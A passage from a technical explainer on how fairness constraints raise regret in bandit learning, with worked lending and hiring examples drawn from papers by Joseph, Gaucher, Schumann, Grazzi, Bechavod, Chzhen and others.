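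The theorem covers roughly the first k³ rounds, but its construction suggests how to extend the bound to longer horizons. If all the means lie within a band of width w instead of 1/3, neighbours are about w/k apart, and telling them apart takes order k³/w² rounds, with a loss of order w in each. Setting k³/w² equal to the horizon T gives w = √(k³/T) and a total regret of order wT = √(k³T). The regret of FairBandits therefore has the right dependence on both k and T, up to logarithmic factors.

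### Ten groups and a million rounds

Suppose the lender has ten groups with repayment rates 1/30 apart, from 36.7% to 66.7%, a horizon of a million rounds and a δ of 0.001. Drawing lots among all ten loses 0.15 per round on average. If the averages again match the true rates, the lender can tell the best group from the worst after about 5,600 rounds. But the intervals of neighbouring groups overlap until about round 626,000, so the lender has to draw lots among all ten until then, by which time the regret is about 94,000.

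For the same repayment rates, UCB's regret is at most about 9,400. The ratio between the two figures is close to the table's factor of ten, although constants and logarithms make both about three times as high as the table's. In practice, chance differences between the averages would break the chain somewhat earlier. Narrower confidence intervals would also shorten the wait, but by the lower bound, no algorithm can reduce it below order k³ on problems of this kind.

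The regret depends more on how the groups' repayment rates are spaced than on the number of groups. It is lower when one group is clearly ahead of all the others than when many groups are spaced at nearly equal intervals. Suppose the best group still repays 66.7% of its loans and the other nine all repay 36.7%. No intermediate groups connect the top with the bottom, so FairBandits drops all nine after about 5,600 rounds, with a regret of about 1,500. UCB's guaranteed upper bound on regret for this problem is about 3,300.

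### When the lender sees each applicant's details

Lenders usually know more about an applicant than a group label. In the contextual version of the problem, each applicant has a list of features, called the context, and each population has its own unknown function that turns features into expected repayment. Joseph and colleagues justify the separate functions with the example of college admissions, where a test score may mean less in a wealthy population that employs tutors. The rule now applies to the expected repayments of the particular applicants in each round.

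The regret added by never favouring a worse candidate depends on how well the learner can tell when it can't predict accurately. Joseph and colleagues show this using an older model, "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. A KWIK learner receives examples one at a time and must either predict each one's value to within ε or answer "I don't know". After an "I don't know", it sees a noisy outcome. The learner is judged by m, the largest number of times it may have to answer "I don't know".

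A KWIK learner can be turned into a fair lender. The lender runs one KWIK learner for each group. If any of them answers "I don't know" about the current applicant, the lender draws lots among all k applicants. Otherwise it puts an interval of ε on either side of each prediction and proceeds with chains as in FairBandits. A group's learner gets feedback only when its applicant receives the loan, which happens in one out of k of the rounds with lots. Each learner can therefore cause about k × m such rounds, and all of them together about k² × m. In every other round the lender loses at most 2kε, because that is the greatest possible length of a chain. Apart from a term of order k³ ln(k/δ), the regret is thus at most of order

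k² m + kεT.

The conversion also works in the other direction. Suppose a fair algorithm must choose between an applicant of unknown quality and an imaginary option of known value, and we vary the known value in small steps. If the algorithm favours the applicant over an option worth 0.5 but favours an option worth 0.6 over the applicant, fairness implies that the applicant's value lies between 0.5 and 0.6. If it gives the applicant and the option equal probability at two or more steps, the KWIK learner outputs "I don't know". The applicant and the option must differ in value in at least one of those steps, so choosing between them with equal probability adds to the algorithm's regret. An algorithm with little regret therefore produces only a limited number of these answers. Fair learning and KWIK learning are thus equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

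### Linear rewards

If expected repayment is a weighted sum of d features, a KWIK learner needs to answer "I don't know" at most order d³/ε⁴ times. With the best choice of ε, the fair lender's regret is then at most of order

T^(4/5) k^(6/5) d^(3/5),

plus the k³ term. This is polynomial in everything, but the horizon must exceed d³k⁶ before the bound is informative. For ten groups and five features, that means 125 million rounds.

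The follow-up paper improves the bound to order d k² √T by constructing confidence intervals specifically for linear rewards. This bound becomes informative after d²k⁴ rounds, or 250,000 in the same example. Over a million rounds it is still 500,000, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is half the most a lender could lose. The remaining factors of k again come from chaining. UCB's regret in a round is at most the width of the chosen applicant's interval, whereas a fair lender may lose the combined width of all the intervals in the chain.

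The follow-up paper also drops the groups from the definition. All applicants share one function, and the rule applies to every pair of applicants, so the guarantee holds for any way of dividing them into groups. The bound becomes d k √T, where k is the largest number of applicants in a round. If the lender can make any number of loans per round, it can lend to everyone chained to an applicant who might be profitable, so with high probability it never turns down a profitable applicant.

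Choosing from a continuous range of options is harder. Suppose the options are the points of a flat shape and the reward rises steadily in one direction, which the learner knows only approximately. The learner can't tell which of two points is better if they are almost level in that direction, and a chain of such pairs connects nearly the whole shape. If the shape has corners, the learner can eventually tell that the best corner is better than every other point. The regret is then at most of order ln T divided by the square of the gap between the two best corners, and Joseph and colleagues prove that some dependence on this gap is unavoidable. With no gap, as on a shape with a curved edge, a fair algorithm's regret can grow in proportion to T.

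### An exponential cost

For some simple rules of creditworthiness, the regret that fairness adds grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each applicant has or lacks each of d attributes, and repays if and only if they have every attribute on an unknown list. The list might consist of a college degree, a clean driving record and no previous default. Logicians call such a rule a conjunction.

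A lender free to be unfair learns the list quickly by assuming that every attribute is on it until somebody without one repays. Each such repayment removes at least one attribute from the lender's list for that applicant's group. With k groups and d attributes each, this can happen at most kd times. Choosing at random finds the creditworthy applicant with probability at least 1/k, so the regret is at most of order k²d. This lender is unfair because it prefers an applicant who has everything on its current list to one who lacks an attribute that may turn out to be irrelevant.

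A KWIK learner is not allowed to make such assumptions. Suppose applicants arrive in order of how many attributes they have, starting with the fewest, and nobody repays. Each default rules out only the lists that the defaulting applicant satisfied. The list could still consist of exactly the next applicant's attributes, since nobody earlier had all of them, and then the next applicant would repay. But the list could also contain all d attributes, and then the next applicant would default. The learner must therefore answer "I don't know" 2^d − 1 times, once for every combination of attributes except the full set.

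The equivalence implies that a fair lender's worst-case regret is at least T/4 for horizons T up to 2^(d−1). With 20 attributes, that is more than 131,000 over about 524,000 rounds. The unfair lender's regret bound of k²d is 80 for two groups, before constants. The exponential regret comes from the attributes and from a sequence of applicants chosen to reveal as little as possible, not from the number of groups, since two are enough for this result.

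### Fixed arms and random contexts

Never favouring a worse candidate adds far less regret if contexts arrive at random and the same arms compete throughout. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026), which also studies manipulated rewards, gives the example of a video platform that chooses which of several creators to show each arriving viewer. The creators are the arms and the viewer's profile is the context. One creator may be best for some viewers and worst for others.

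They extend the rule from the contexts that occur to every context that could occur, and call this uniform fairness. With probability at least 1 − δ, in every round and for every possible viewer, the platform may favour one creator over another only if that creator really is better for that viewer. A guarantee that covered only the viewers who arrived could leave unfair treatment in place for rare kinds of viewer.

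Zhang and Wang study rewards that are linear in the context. Under their assumptions, minimax regret grows as ln T without the rule. They prove that it grows as ln² T with uniform fairness and a δ of order 1/T. The upper and lower bounds match, so fairness adds exactly one logarithmic factor to the regret.

The lower bound uses two creators. The viewer's profile is a number x, drawn uniformly from −1 to 1. The first creator's expected reward is x and the second's is an unknown constant θ, so the first is better for viewers above θ and the second for viewers below it. After t rounds, a platform can estimate θ to within about 1/√t. If it follows its estimate, it picks the worse creator only for viewers within about that distance of θ. The chance that a viewer falls in that range is of order 1/√t, and so is the loss when one does. The expected loss in round t is therefore of order 1/t, which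 adds up to order ln T over T rounds.

Within the band, a fair platform is not allowed to follow its best estimate. It has to show both creators equally often to a viewer until the chance of ranking them wrongly is about 1/T. This takes a margin of error of order √(ln T / t), which widens the band by a factor of √(ln T). The chance that a viewer falls in the band and the loss there both rise by this factor, so the loss per round is of order ln T / t. Over T rounds this adds up to order ln² T, compared with ln T without the fairness constraint. Over a million rounds, ln T is 13.8, so the regret could rise about fourteenfold if the constants were equal. But both rates are much smaller than √T for long horizons.

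The algorithm that achieves this rate begins with a number of random picks proportional to ln T. It uses these to make a rough estimate for each arm and rule out arms far behind for the current viewer. It then compares the remaining arms using all the data so far, links those whose estimates are within a shrinking threshold of each other into chains, and picks at random from the top chain. In simulations with ten arms over 5,000 rounds, Zhang and Wang found regret on the same overall scale as standard learning algorithms, with far fewer unfair decisions.

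This is compatible with a wait of k³ rounds because the two results concern different problems. On the ladder of Joseph and colleagues, the same arms are nearly tied in every round. Zhang and Wang assume that near-ties are rare, with a probability at most proportional to the size of the difference, and that every arm is clearly the best for some fixed share of the contexts. Each arm therefore keeps getting trials in contexts where picking it adds no regret, and these trials also help to identify the best arm in contexts where it is unclear. A ladder without contexts violates the second assumption because its lower arms are never the best.

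They also hold the number of arms, k, fixed while T grows, so the rate ln² T does not show how regret grows with k. Multiplying out the constants in their proof of the upper bound gives a factor of at least k⁸, though a sharper analysis might reduce it. For a platform with many creators, this factor could matter more than the extra logarithm.

Zhang and Wang also allow rewards that vary smoothly with the context without being linear. Under further conditions on how the arms' rewards diverge, the rule raises regret by at most a power of ln T. With two features, rewards that are smooth to the second order and near-ties as rare as in the linear case, regret grows roughly as T^(1/3) with or without the rule. For two arms, an algorithm that Hu and colleagues designed without a fairness rule already satisfies uniform fairness, because showing that one arm is worse also shows that the other is best.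 With three or more arms, the data can show that an arm is not the best without showing how it compares with the other inferior arms. An ordinary algorithm can drop the arm at that point, but a fair one must wait until the data show that the arm is worse than every arm it keeps.

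## What does it cost when scores are biased or cannot be compared across groups?

The fairness rules so far assume that the rewards the learner sees are accurate. But a lender may have to wait years to learn whether borrowers repay, and may rely on an early score instead, such as a loan officer's assessment. If the officer scores one group too low, a lender who trusts the scores can pass over better applicants in every round. Correcting the bias also adds regret, because the lender must first measure it, which can require lending to people who are plainly bad risks.

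### Learning from biased scores

Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, model this problem with two groups. Each action the learner can take has a list of d features, x, and a group label, z, which is +1 or −1. Its true reward is a weighted sum of the features, x·γ, with unknown weights γ that are the same for both groups. The learner never sees this reward. It sees only

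score = x·γ + zω + noise,

where ω is an unknown bias and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If ω is 0.1, the scores of one group are 0.1 too high on average and those of the other are 0.1 too low.

Regret is the true reward lost compared with always taking the best action. No rule restricts the learner's choices, so none of the regret arises at the population level and all of it comes from learning. The "price" in the paper's title is therefore the true reward lost to unfair scores by a learner designed only to maximize that reward.

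A learner that ignores the bias can lose far more. Suppose the best applicant in group A is worth 0.7 and the best in group B is worth 0.8, but biased scoring adds 0.1 to A's score and subtracts 0.1 from B's. Their average scores are then 0.8 for A and 0.7 for B. A lender who trusts the scores picks A every time and loses 0.1 per round, or 100,000 over a million rounds.

### Why sampling the promising actions can fail

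Ordinary bandit algorithms soon concentrate on actions that could still be the best, which can leave the learner stuck when scores are biased. Suppose the lender has narrowed the choice to one type of applicant from each group, and both types have an average score of 0.5. It may be that A is really worth 0.55 and B 0.45, and the officer marks A down and B up by 0.05, or it may be the other way round. The scores of these two types look the same in both cases, so the lender can't learn which is better by making more loans to them.

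A third type of applicant can reveal whether the officer marks group B up or down, if the group also contains people who have none of the features that count towards repayment. Their true worth is zero, so their average score equals the bias, which is 0.05 if the officer marks B up and −0.05 if the officer marks B down. But each loan to them loses 0.55, and with this much noise it takes at least several hundred loans to tell the two averages apart.

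Bias raises regret on the hardest problems. Let ρ be the true difference between the two promising actions. Finding out which is better takes on the order of 1/ρ² picks, with or without bias. Without bias, the learner can use the promising actions themselves and loses at most ρ per pick, which leads to the usual regret of order √T over T rounds. With bias, it must pick the bad action to find out and loses a constant amount each time, for a total of about 1/ρ². A learner that never finds out may lose ρ per round, or ρT in total. The two totals are equal when ρ is about 1/T^(1/3), which gives regret of order T^(2/3).

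Gaucher and colleagues turn this argument into a lower bound. With at least two features, there are action sets for which every algorithm has regret of at least about κ^(1/3) T^(2/3) / 22 on some problem. With only one feature, at most two actions can be best, and regret of order √T is possible.

The constant κ measures how hard the bias is to estimate, as the number of picks needed to bring the variance of the estimate down to 1. It depends on how well the features predict the group. If no flat boundary through the origin separates the two groups' features, κ is 1. If such boundaries exist, let m be the largest ratio, among them, of the distance to the nearest action to the distance to the farthest. Then κ = ((1 + m)/(1 − m))². An m of 0.5 gives a κ of 9 and roughly doubles the regret, while an m of 0.8 gives a κ of 81 and multiplies the regret by 4.3, because the learner can hardly tell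 an effect of the features from an effect of the group when the groups differ this sharply.

The table compares the rates without constants or logarithms.

| Rounds | Unbiased scores, √T | Biased scores, κ = 1 | Biased scores, κ = 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 464 | 2,008 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 43,267 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 215,443 | 932,170 |

Ignoring constants, the two rates differ by a factor of T^(1/6), which is ten at a million rounds. The constants matter too, and with κ = 1 the lower bound guarantees regret of only about 460. But T^(1/6) keeps growing with T, so it eventually outweighs any constant.

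### Fair Phased Elimination

Gaucher and colleagues' algorithm works in phases, and the target precision, ε, halves from each phase to the next.

1. Within each group, the algorithm samples the remaining actions until it knows their average scores to within ε. It drops those that trail the best of their own group by more than 3ε. The bias shifts every score in a group equally, so it doesn't affect these comparisons.
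2. If ε has fallen to about (κ ln T / T)^(1/3), the algorithm gives up on estimating the bias more precisely. It takes the action that looks best for all the remaining rounds.
3. Otherwise it makes separate picks to estimate the bias to within ε. It may use any action for this, even one it has dropped, and it chooses the mix that loses the least reward for the precision it needs.
4. It subtracts the estimated bias from the scores. If the best action of one group now leads the best of the other by at least 4ε, it drops the other group and no longer needs to know the bias.

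Without the second step, the algorithm could keep taking bad actions for the whole horizon to settle a tiny difference. Over a million rounds with κ = 1, it stops trying to settle the difference at a precision of about 0.024. If it then chooses the wrong group, it loses about that much per round, up to a constant factor. For long horizons, the total regret is at most of order κ^(1/3) T^(2/3) (ln T)^(1/3). Apart from constants, this exceeds the lower bound by a factor of (ln T)^(1/3), which is 2.4 at a million rounds.

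### When removing the bias is free

Many problems are easier than the worst case. For fixed gaps, the regret of Fair Phased Elimination is roughly of order

max(d / Δ_min, κ_Δ / Δ_between²) × ln T.

Here Δ_min is the gap between the best action and the second best, and Δ_between is the gap between the best actions of the two groups. κ_Δ is the smallest regret at which the learner can estimate the bias with a variance of 1. The first term would remain even if the learner knew which group contained the best action, because it would still have to find that action. The second term is the regret from estimating the bias. When the first term is larger, the bias does not change the order of the regret.

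With five features, a Δ_min of 0.01 and a κ_Δ of 1, the first term is 500. If the best actions of the two groups differ by 0.2, the second term is 25, and removing the bias increases regret by at most a constant factor. If they differ by 0.01, the second term is 10,000, twenty times the first. The two terms are equal at a difference of about 0.045. Gaucher and colleagues prove that both terms are unavoidable for some sets of actions with four or more features, at least for very long horizons. Over a million rounds, the algorithm would stop trying to resolve a difference of 0.01 before its regret grew that large.

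Neither bound depends on the size of the bias. A lender needs the same precision to correct a bias of 0.5 as one of 0.05, so correcting a severe bias adds no more regret than correcting a mild one, though ignoring the severe one would add more.

### Many groups and the assumption of equal averages

A learner can separate bias from merit only if it assumes something about how the groups compare. Gaucher and her co-authors assume that the features have the same weights in both groups. This assumption fails if a test score means less in one group than in the other, as in the admissions example of Joseph and colleagues. The learner would then attribute part of that difference to the examiners' bias.

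Schumann, Lang and colleagues (2022), in *Group Fairness in Bandits with Biased Feedback*, allow each arm its own weights and let the bias vary with the features. They assume instead that all groups have the same average true reward, which the user has to specify when there are more than two groups. In their example, a lender sees an applicant's down payment at once and the final repayment much later, and only the down payment is biased.

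Their algorithm, GroupFairTopInterval, picks an arm at random in round t with probability 1/t^(1/3). In the other rounds it estimates each arm's expected score, subtracts the average that it estimates for the arm's group at the same features, and adds the common average. It then picks the arm with the highest result, after a margin for error. With n arms and m groups, and leaving out constants that describe the spread of the features, the regret in true reward is at most roughly of order

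√(dn ln T) × T^(2/3) + (dnm ln² T)^(3/2).

The published theorem has an exponent of 2/3 on the second term, but the proof sketch arrives at 3/2.

The number of groups, m, appears only in the second term, which depends on T only through logarithms. When T is large, dividing the same arms among more groups therefore adds almost nothing to the bound. But each group must have at least two arms, so more groups usually mean more arms. With a fixed number of arms per group, the first term grows as √m and the second as m³, so going from two groups to ten multiplies the first by about 2.2 and the second by 125.

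The factor T^(2/3) comes partly from the design of the algorithm, which makes about 1.5 × T^(2/3) random picks, or 15,000 in a million rounds, however easy the problem is.

The bound also assumes that both groups repay the same amount per loan on average. If group B really repays 0.1 less, the algorithm treats the difference as bias and adds 0.1 to the estimate for every applicant from B. The lender then accepts applicants from B who are up to 0.1 worse than the alternative, and true regret grows in proportion to T.

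Choosing between the groups at random is a poor substitute for correcting the scores, even when the groups' averages are equal. An earlier version of the work, *Group Fairness in Bandit Arm Selection* (Schumann, Lang and colleagues, 2020), considers a learner that picks a group at random and then takes the best arm in it, and argues that its regret is linear. For example, if each of two groups sends one applicant per round, each applicant's true worth may be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The better applicant is then worth 2/3 on average and a randomly chosen one 1/2, so the learner loses an average of 1/6 per round even though the groups are identical.

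### When past decisions change later rewards

A group's low repayment rate may be genuine and still result from earlier decisions. If banks have long refused loans to a group, its members may have had less chance to build businesses and savings. Tang, Ho and Liu (2020), in *Fair Bandit Learning with Delayed Impact of Actions*, let the reward from each group depend on how often the learner has chosen it before.

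Each of K groups is an arm. In every round, the learner sets the share of loans, or the probability of a loan, for each group. The mean reward per loan is an unknown smooth function of the group's past shares, with more weight on recent rounds. A second unknown function gives a measure of how each group is faring, and an auditor reports a noisy value of it for every group in every round. The measures should stay within a set tolerance of each other across groups. Tang and colleagues build this requirement into the learner's objective as a weighted term:

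utility = Σ (share of group k × reward per loan + weight_k × measure_k).

Regret is the utility a learner loses compared with the best fixed set of shares. A learner with low regret is therefore close to the best balance for the chosen weights, but it may still exceed the tolerance. A policy that adapts the shares to the history might do better than any fixed shares.

Standard algorithms can have linear regret in this model. Suppose each of three groups yields 1/(1 + p) per loan when it gets a share p of the loans, the effect is immediate, and the fairness weights are zero. UCB picks one group with certainty in every round, so that group's share is 1 and the reward is 1/2. Splitting the loans equally yields 3/4 per loan. UCB therefore loses 0.25 per round however much data it collects, because it never tries a mixture.

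Tang and colleagues' algorithm tries mixtures from a grid of possible shares and keeps an upper confidence bound for each. To estimate a group's reward from the single loan it observes, it divides the observed reward by the probability of choosing that group. When past decisions matter, it keeps the same mixture for a whole phase and discards the data from the start of the phase, while the effects of the previous mixture fade. For example, if each round counts 0.9 times as much as the next, a past decision has lost more than 99% of its weight after 50 rounds.

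With K groups and T rounds, the regret is at most of order K T^(2/3) (ln T)^(1/3), and with at least four groups, every algorithm has regret of order K T^(2/3) on some problems. For ten groups and a million rounds, K T^(2/3) is 100,000, compared with 3,162 for the √(KT) of an ordinary bandit. Regret here also grows in proportion to K rather than √K.

The power 2/3 arises here because the learner must find the best share on a continuous scale, which is a different reason than with biased scores. A grid with steps of size s may miss the best share by s, which adds about sT to the regret. Learning which of the 1/s grid points is best adds about √(T/s). These two terms both equal about T^(2/3) when s is about 1/T^(1/3). The upper bound has the same order when the fairness weights are zero, which suggests that the effect of past decisions, rather than fairness, causes the higher rate.

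### Ranking candidates within their own group

Sometimes there is no common scale on which to correct the scores. A university that hires in several disciplines can't compare candidates by citations, because citation counts differ greatly between fields. Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, propose choosing the candidate who stands highest within their own group. A candidate's relative rank is the share of the group with a lower reward:

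relative rank = F_a(reward),

where F_a is the cumulative distribution function of rewards in group a. A candidate who is better than 90% of historians ranks ahead of one who is better than 80% of chemists, whatever their citation counts. A policy is group meritocratic fair if it always chooses the candidate with the highest relative rank.

In each round of the basic model, one candidate arrives from each of K groups, and candidates from different groups are independent. If rewards vary continuously, relative ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, so each group has a 1/K probability of providing the highest-ranked candidate. The rule therefore selects from each group equally often in the long run, without a quota.

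The learner knows neither the weights that turn features into rewards nor the distribution of rewards in each group. The algorithm, Fair-Greedy, estimates both in each round:

1. From the first half of the past rounds, it estimates the weights, using the features and observed rewards of the candidates it chose.
2. It applies these weights to all the candidates who appeared in the second half, chosen or not. This gives an estimated distribution of rewards for each group.
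3. It finds where each current candidate falls in the estimated distribution of their own group, and picks the one with the highest rank.

The algorithm needs no deliberate exploration. Even when the estimated weights are wrong, the estimated ranks have the same distribution in every group, so each group still has a 1/K chance of being selected on average. Splitting the history in two keeps the estimated weights independent of the candidates used for the ranking.

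Grazzi and colleagues measure fair regret, the sum over all rounds of the difference between the highest relative rank available and the rank of the candidate chosen. With high probability, and leaving out logarithms, it is at most of order

K³ + √(dT).

The K³ term covers the early rounds, when the estimated ranks may still be too rough to guarantee every group a reasonable chance of being selected regardless of the history. The second term is the usual rate for learning linear rewards. With ten groups and five features, the K³ term is 1,000, and the second term overtakes it after 200,000 rounds, ignoring constants. There is no lower bound to show whether the K³ term is necessary.

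A second version of the algorithm handles a pool in which candidates from G groups turn up at random. Its regret bound grows as the smallest group gets rarer, because the learner needs enough members of a group to rank them. If one of five groups makes up 2% of the candidates instead of 20%, the √T term becomes about 3 times larger and the term for the early rounds about 32 times larger.

### The loss in ordinary reward

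Fair regret is measured in ranks, so an employer with low fair regret can still lose a lot of reward. Grazzi and colleagues prove that when two groups have different reward distributions, always choosing the candidate with the highest true within-group rank leads to linear ordinary regret with positive probability.

Suppose rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 in group A and between 0.5 and 1.5 in group B. One candidate comes from each group, and their ranks within their groups, a and b, are each uniform between 0 and 1. The candidate from A yields a reward of a, and the candidate from B yields b + 0.5.

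The unconstrained benchmark takes B unless a exceeds b by more than 0.5, which happens in one round out of eight. On average it earns

1 + 1/48 = 49/48,

where 1 is the mean reward of group B and 1/48 is the average gain from switching to A when A is better. The fair policy takes the higher rank. The higher of two ranks is 2/3 on average, and half the time the candidate comes from B and brings an extra 0.5, so it earns

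2/3 + 1/4 = 44/48.

The fair policy loses 5/48 per round, or about 0.104, which is 10% of the unconstrained benchmark's reward. Over a million rounds, the loss is about 104,000. The fair policy and the benchmark disagree in three rounds out of eight, and each time the fair policy picks the candidate with the lower reward, which the rule of Joseph and colleagues forbids.

Choosing by rank can lose reward even when both groups have the same average reward, if the spread differs. If rewards in B lie between 0.4 and 0.6 instead, both groups average 0.5, so correcting for group averages would change nothing. Choosing by rank still loses about 0.027 per round, because a high rank in B brings only slightly more reward than a low one.

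### When the measured cost is a gain

The loss of 0.104 per round applies when the scores are true rewards. Suppose instead that the two groups are equally good and an assessor adds 0.5 to every score in B. An employer who picks the highest score then earns a true reward of 7/12 per round, because the bias leads them to pass over many better candidates from A. Picking the highest rank earns 2/3, which is the best possible. With the same scores and decisions as before, picking by rank instead of by score now gains 1/12, or about 0.083, per round.

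The truth may lie between these cases. The next table keeps the scores as they are and varies how much of the 0.5 is a real difference between the groups.

| Real difference | Highest score | Highest rank | Highest true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (all bias) | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.1 | 0.671 | 0.717 | 0.722 |
| 0.222 | 0.778 | 0.778 | 0.801 |
| 0.5 (no bias) | 1.021 | 0.917 | 1.021 |

Choosing by rank earns more true reward than choosing by score if more than five ninths of the difference is bias, and less if the share is smaller. When only part of the difference is bias, a learner that could estimate the bias and correct for exactly that amount would do better than either method.

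The employer can't tell from the scores which row applies, since every row produces the same scores. The employer would need extra information, such as later performance that the assessor did not influence, or would have to assume either equal averages or equal weights on the features.

Scores can also differ between groups for reasons other than bias. Grazzi and colleagues mention groups that have acquired fewer skills because they had less money. If those skills matter for the job, an employer who chooses candidates by their rank within their own group loses reward, and the reason to do so is fairness to the candidates. When the scores are citations in different disciplines, there is no loss or gain to measure, because adding historians' citations to chemists' gives no meaningful total.

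The same ambiguity affects how researchers report the price of fairness. In simulations, Schumann and colleagues can calculate regret in true reward because they added the bias themselves. They can't do this on real data, so they define the price of fairness as the extra regret in observed reward compared with a standard algorithm. If their assumption of equal averages is correct, this measure counts some decisions that raised true reward as losses.

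## Does requiring equal decision or error rates across groups slow learning?

A lender who makes one loan per round has to choose between groups, but one who decides on applicants one at a time can accept everyone who looks creditworthy. Fairness then concerns how often the lender accepts, or wrongly refuses, members of each group. Requiring equal rates across groups sometimes leaves the growth of regret unchanged and sometimes makes regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The effect depends largely on whether the rates must be equal in every round or only over the whole run, and on the order in which applicants arrive.

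### Which rates must be equal

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the lender to accept the same share of every group but, unlike a quota, doesn't fix that share in advance. In 2016, Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed comparing error rates instead. The false negative rate is the share the lender refuses among people who would repay, and the false positive rate is the share it accepts among people who would default. Equalized odds requires both rates to be the same for every group, while equal opportunity requires this of only one of them.

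Suppose 80 of 100 applicants from group A would repay and 50 of 100 from group B. A lender with perfect foresight accepts exactly those 130 people and makes no errors, so it satisfies equalized odds with no loss of accuracy. But its acceptance rates are 80% and 50%, which violates demographic parity. To accept 65% of each group, the lender must refuse 15 applicants from A who would repay and accept 15 from B who would not. This produces 30 wrong decisions out of 200, as does any other common rate between 50% and 80%. Demographic parity therefore adds 0.15 errors per decision here, however much the lender learns. Equalized odds can also add errors that learning does not remove if the lender predicts repayment better for one group than for the other.

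The rules also require different data. A lender can check demographic parity from its decisions alone, but error rates depend on who would have repaid, and the lender never learns this for applicants it refuses.

### Equal opportunity when refusals hide the outcome

*Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback* (Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for two groups. Applicants arrive at random from a fixed population that the lender doesn't know. In each round, the lender picks a classifier (a rule that accepts or refuses people based on their features and group) from a finite set, or a random mix of these classifiers. Regret is the number of extra errors compared with the best mix whose false positive rates differ between the groups by at most γ. With high probability, the difference for the lender's own mix must stay within γ + β in every round,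 where β is a small extra tolerance.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Accept everyone for about √T rounds.
2. Use the outcomes to estimate the false positive rates of every mix, and keep the mixes whose estimated rates are close enough.
3. Run a bandit algorithm on the remaining mixes until the end.

Accepting everyone satisfies the fairness rule, because both groups then have a false positive rate of 100%. It also reveals every outcome and adds at most √T to the regret. An average over √T outcomes has an error of about 1/√(√T), or 1/T^(1/4), which determines how small β can be. The third step adds regret of order √T, as learning without a fairness rule would, so the total is still of order √T, apart from logarithms.

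In the third step, the lender again doesn't see whether refused applicants would have repaid. The algorithm therefore scores decisions differently, counting 0 for accepting someone who repays, 2 for accepting someone who defaults and 1 for any refusal. The lender can always calculate this score because a refusal counts 1 whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Compared with counting errors, it adds 1 for every applicant who would default, whatever the lender decides, so the differences between classifiers stay the same.

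A longer first step allows a smaller tolerance. Regret of order T^(2α) allows an extra tolerance of order 1/T^α, for any α between 1/4 and 1/2. The table shows this tradeoff for a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| α | Extra tolerance, percentage points | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 3.2 | 1,000 |
| 1/3 | 1.0 | 10,000 |
| 2/5 | 0.4 | 63,096 |
| 1/2 | 0.1 | 1,000,000 |

Halving the tolerance quadruples the regret, and at a tolerance of a tenth of a percentage point the bound no longer guarantees anything. If the tolerance instead stays at one percentage point however long the run is, the first step always takes about 10,000 rounds. Ordinary learning takes 100 million rounds to add as much regret as that first step.

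Bechavod and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this trade-off by more than constant and logarithmic factors. In their hard problem, accepting everyone or refusing everyone is wrong half the time, while each of two other classifiers is wrong only about a quarter of the time. One of these two has equal false positive rates across groups, and the other's rates differ by four times the tolerance. The applicants come from one of two nearly identical populations, and the population determines which classifier has equal rates. Telling the populations apart takes order 1/β² rounds. Until then, using either classifier more than about a quarter of the time risks breaking the rule. The lender must therefore accept everyone or refuse everyone in about half the rounds, and in each of those it makes at least a quarter of an error more, on average. The proof establishes how regret grows,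 but its constants are too small to give a useful figure for a million rounds.

This added regret is small compared with the regret from never favouring a worse candidate, which can grow exponentially with the number of attributes that might matter for repayment. For equal false positive rates, the bound depends on the number of possible classifiers only through its logarithm. With 20 attributes and a separate list of required ones for each of two groups, there are 2^40 classifiers. Over 524,000 rounds, the bound is about 25,000 before constants and further logarithms, compared with more than 131,000 under the stricter rule. Equal opportunity is easier to guarantee because it concerns group averages instead of every pair of applicants, and because applicants arrive at random instead of in the least informative order.

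The theorem covers two groups that each contain a substantial share of would-be defaulters. If one group's would-be defaulters make up only a share s of all applicants, the lender needs about 1/(sβ²) rounds to estimate that group's rate. The same calculation suggests that with G equal groups, the first step lengthens in proportion to G.

### Equal rates over the whole run

The tolerance can be much smaller when a rule applies only to totals at the end of the run. Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues (2023), in *Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness*, consider a public agency that spends money on people from several groups. Average spending per person in each group must be within a tolerance τ of the overall average. If each approved application counts as spending 1 and each refusal as 0, this requirement is demographic parity.

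The tolerance τ cannot reasonably be much smaller than the imbalance that chance alone produces. Suppose the agency tosses a fair coin for every applicant and the two groups are equally large. After a million rounds, each group is typically about 350 approvals away from its proportional share, or 0.07% of the group's expected size. If τ were 0.01%, these random decisions would break the rule almost nine times out of ten. The chance imbalance grows as √T, so relative to the number of rounds it shrinks as 1/√T. A total tolerance of order √T is therefore the natural target. Earlier methods for people with continuously varying features needed at least order T^(3/4), which for a million rounds is about 32,000 instead of 1,000.

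The algorithm gives each constraint a price, starting at zero. There are two constraints per group, one against spending too much and one against spending too little, and one for the total budget. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. For each possible decision, it estimates the reward, with an optimistic allowance for error, and subtracts the prices of the constraints that the decision would use up.
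2. It takes the decision with the highest result.
3. It raises the price of each constraint whose estimated use in this round exceeded the allowance, and lowers the other prices, though never below zero. The change equals a step size, η, times the difference.

Optimisation theory calls such prices dual variables. Suppose group A has received too many approvals, so that the constraints "A too high" and "B too low" each have a price of 0.1. If the two groups are equal in size, approving someone from A uses up half a unit of each constraint, for a total penalty of 0.1, while approving someone from B earns a bonus of 0.1. An applicant from A must now be worth at least 0.1 more than a refusal, while one from B can be worth up to 0.1 less. The prices thus give each group its own threshold, which shifts as the prices change until the rates balance.

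If the step size is too small, the prices rise too slowly and spending exceeds its limits by about p/η, where p is the size of the ideal prices. If it is too large, it adds about ηT to the regret. The best choice is about p/√T, but nobody knows p beforehand. The algorithm therefore starts with 1/√T and doubles the step size whenever spending exceeds its allowance by more than a set amount of order √T. It also aims slightly below the official limits, which leaves room for these excesses. With high probability, all the constraints hold at the end and regret against the best policy within the limits is at most of order

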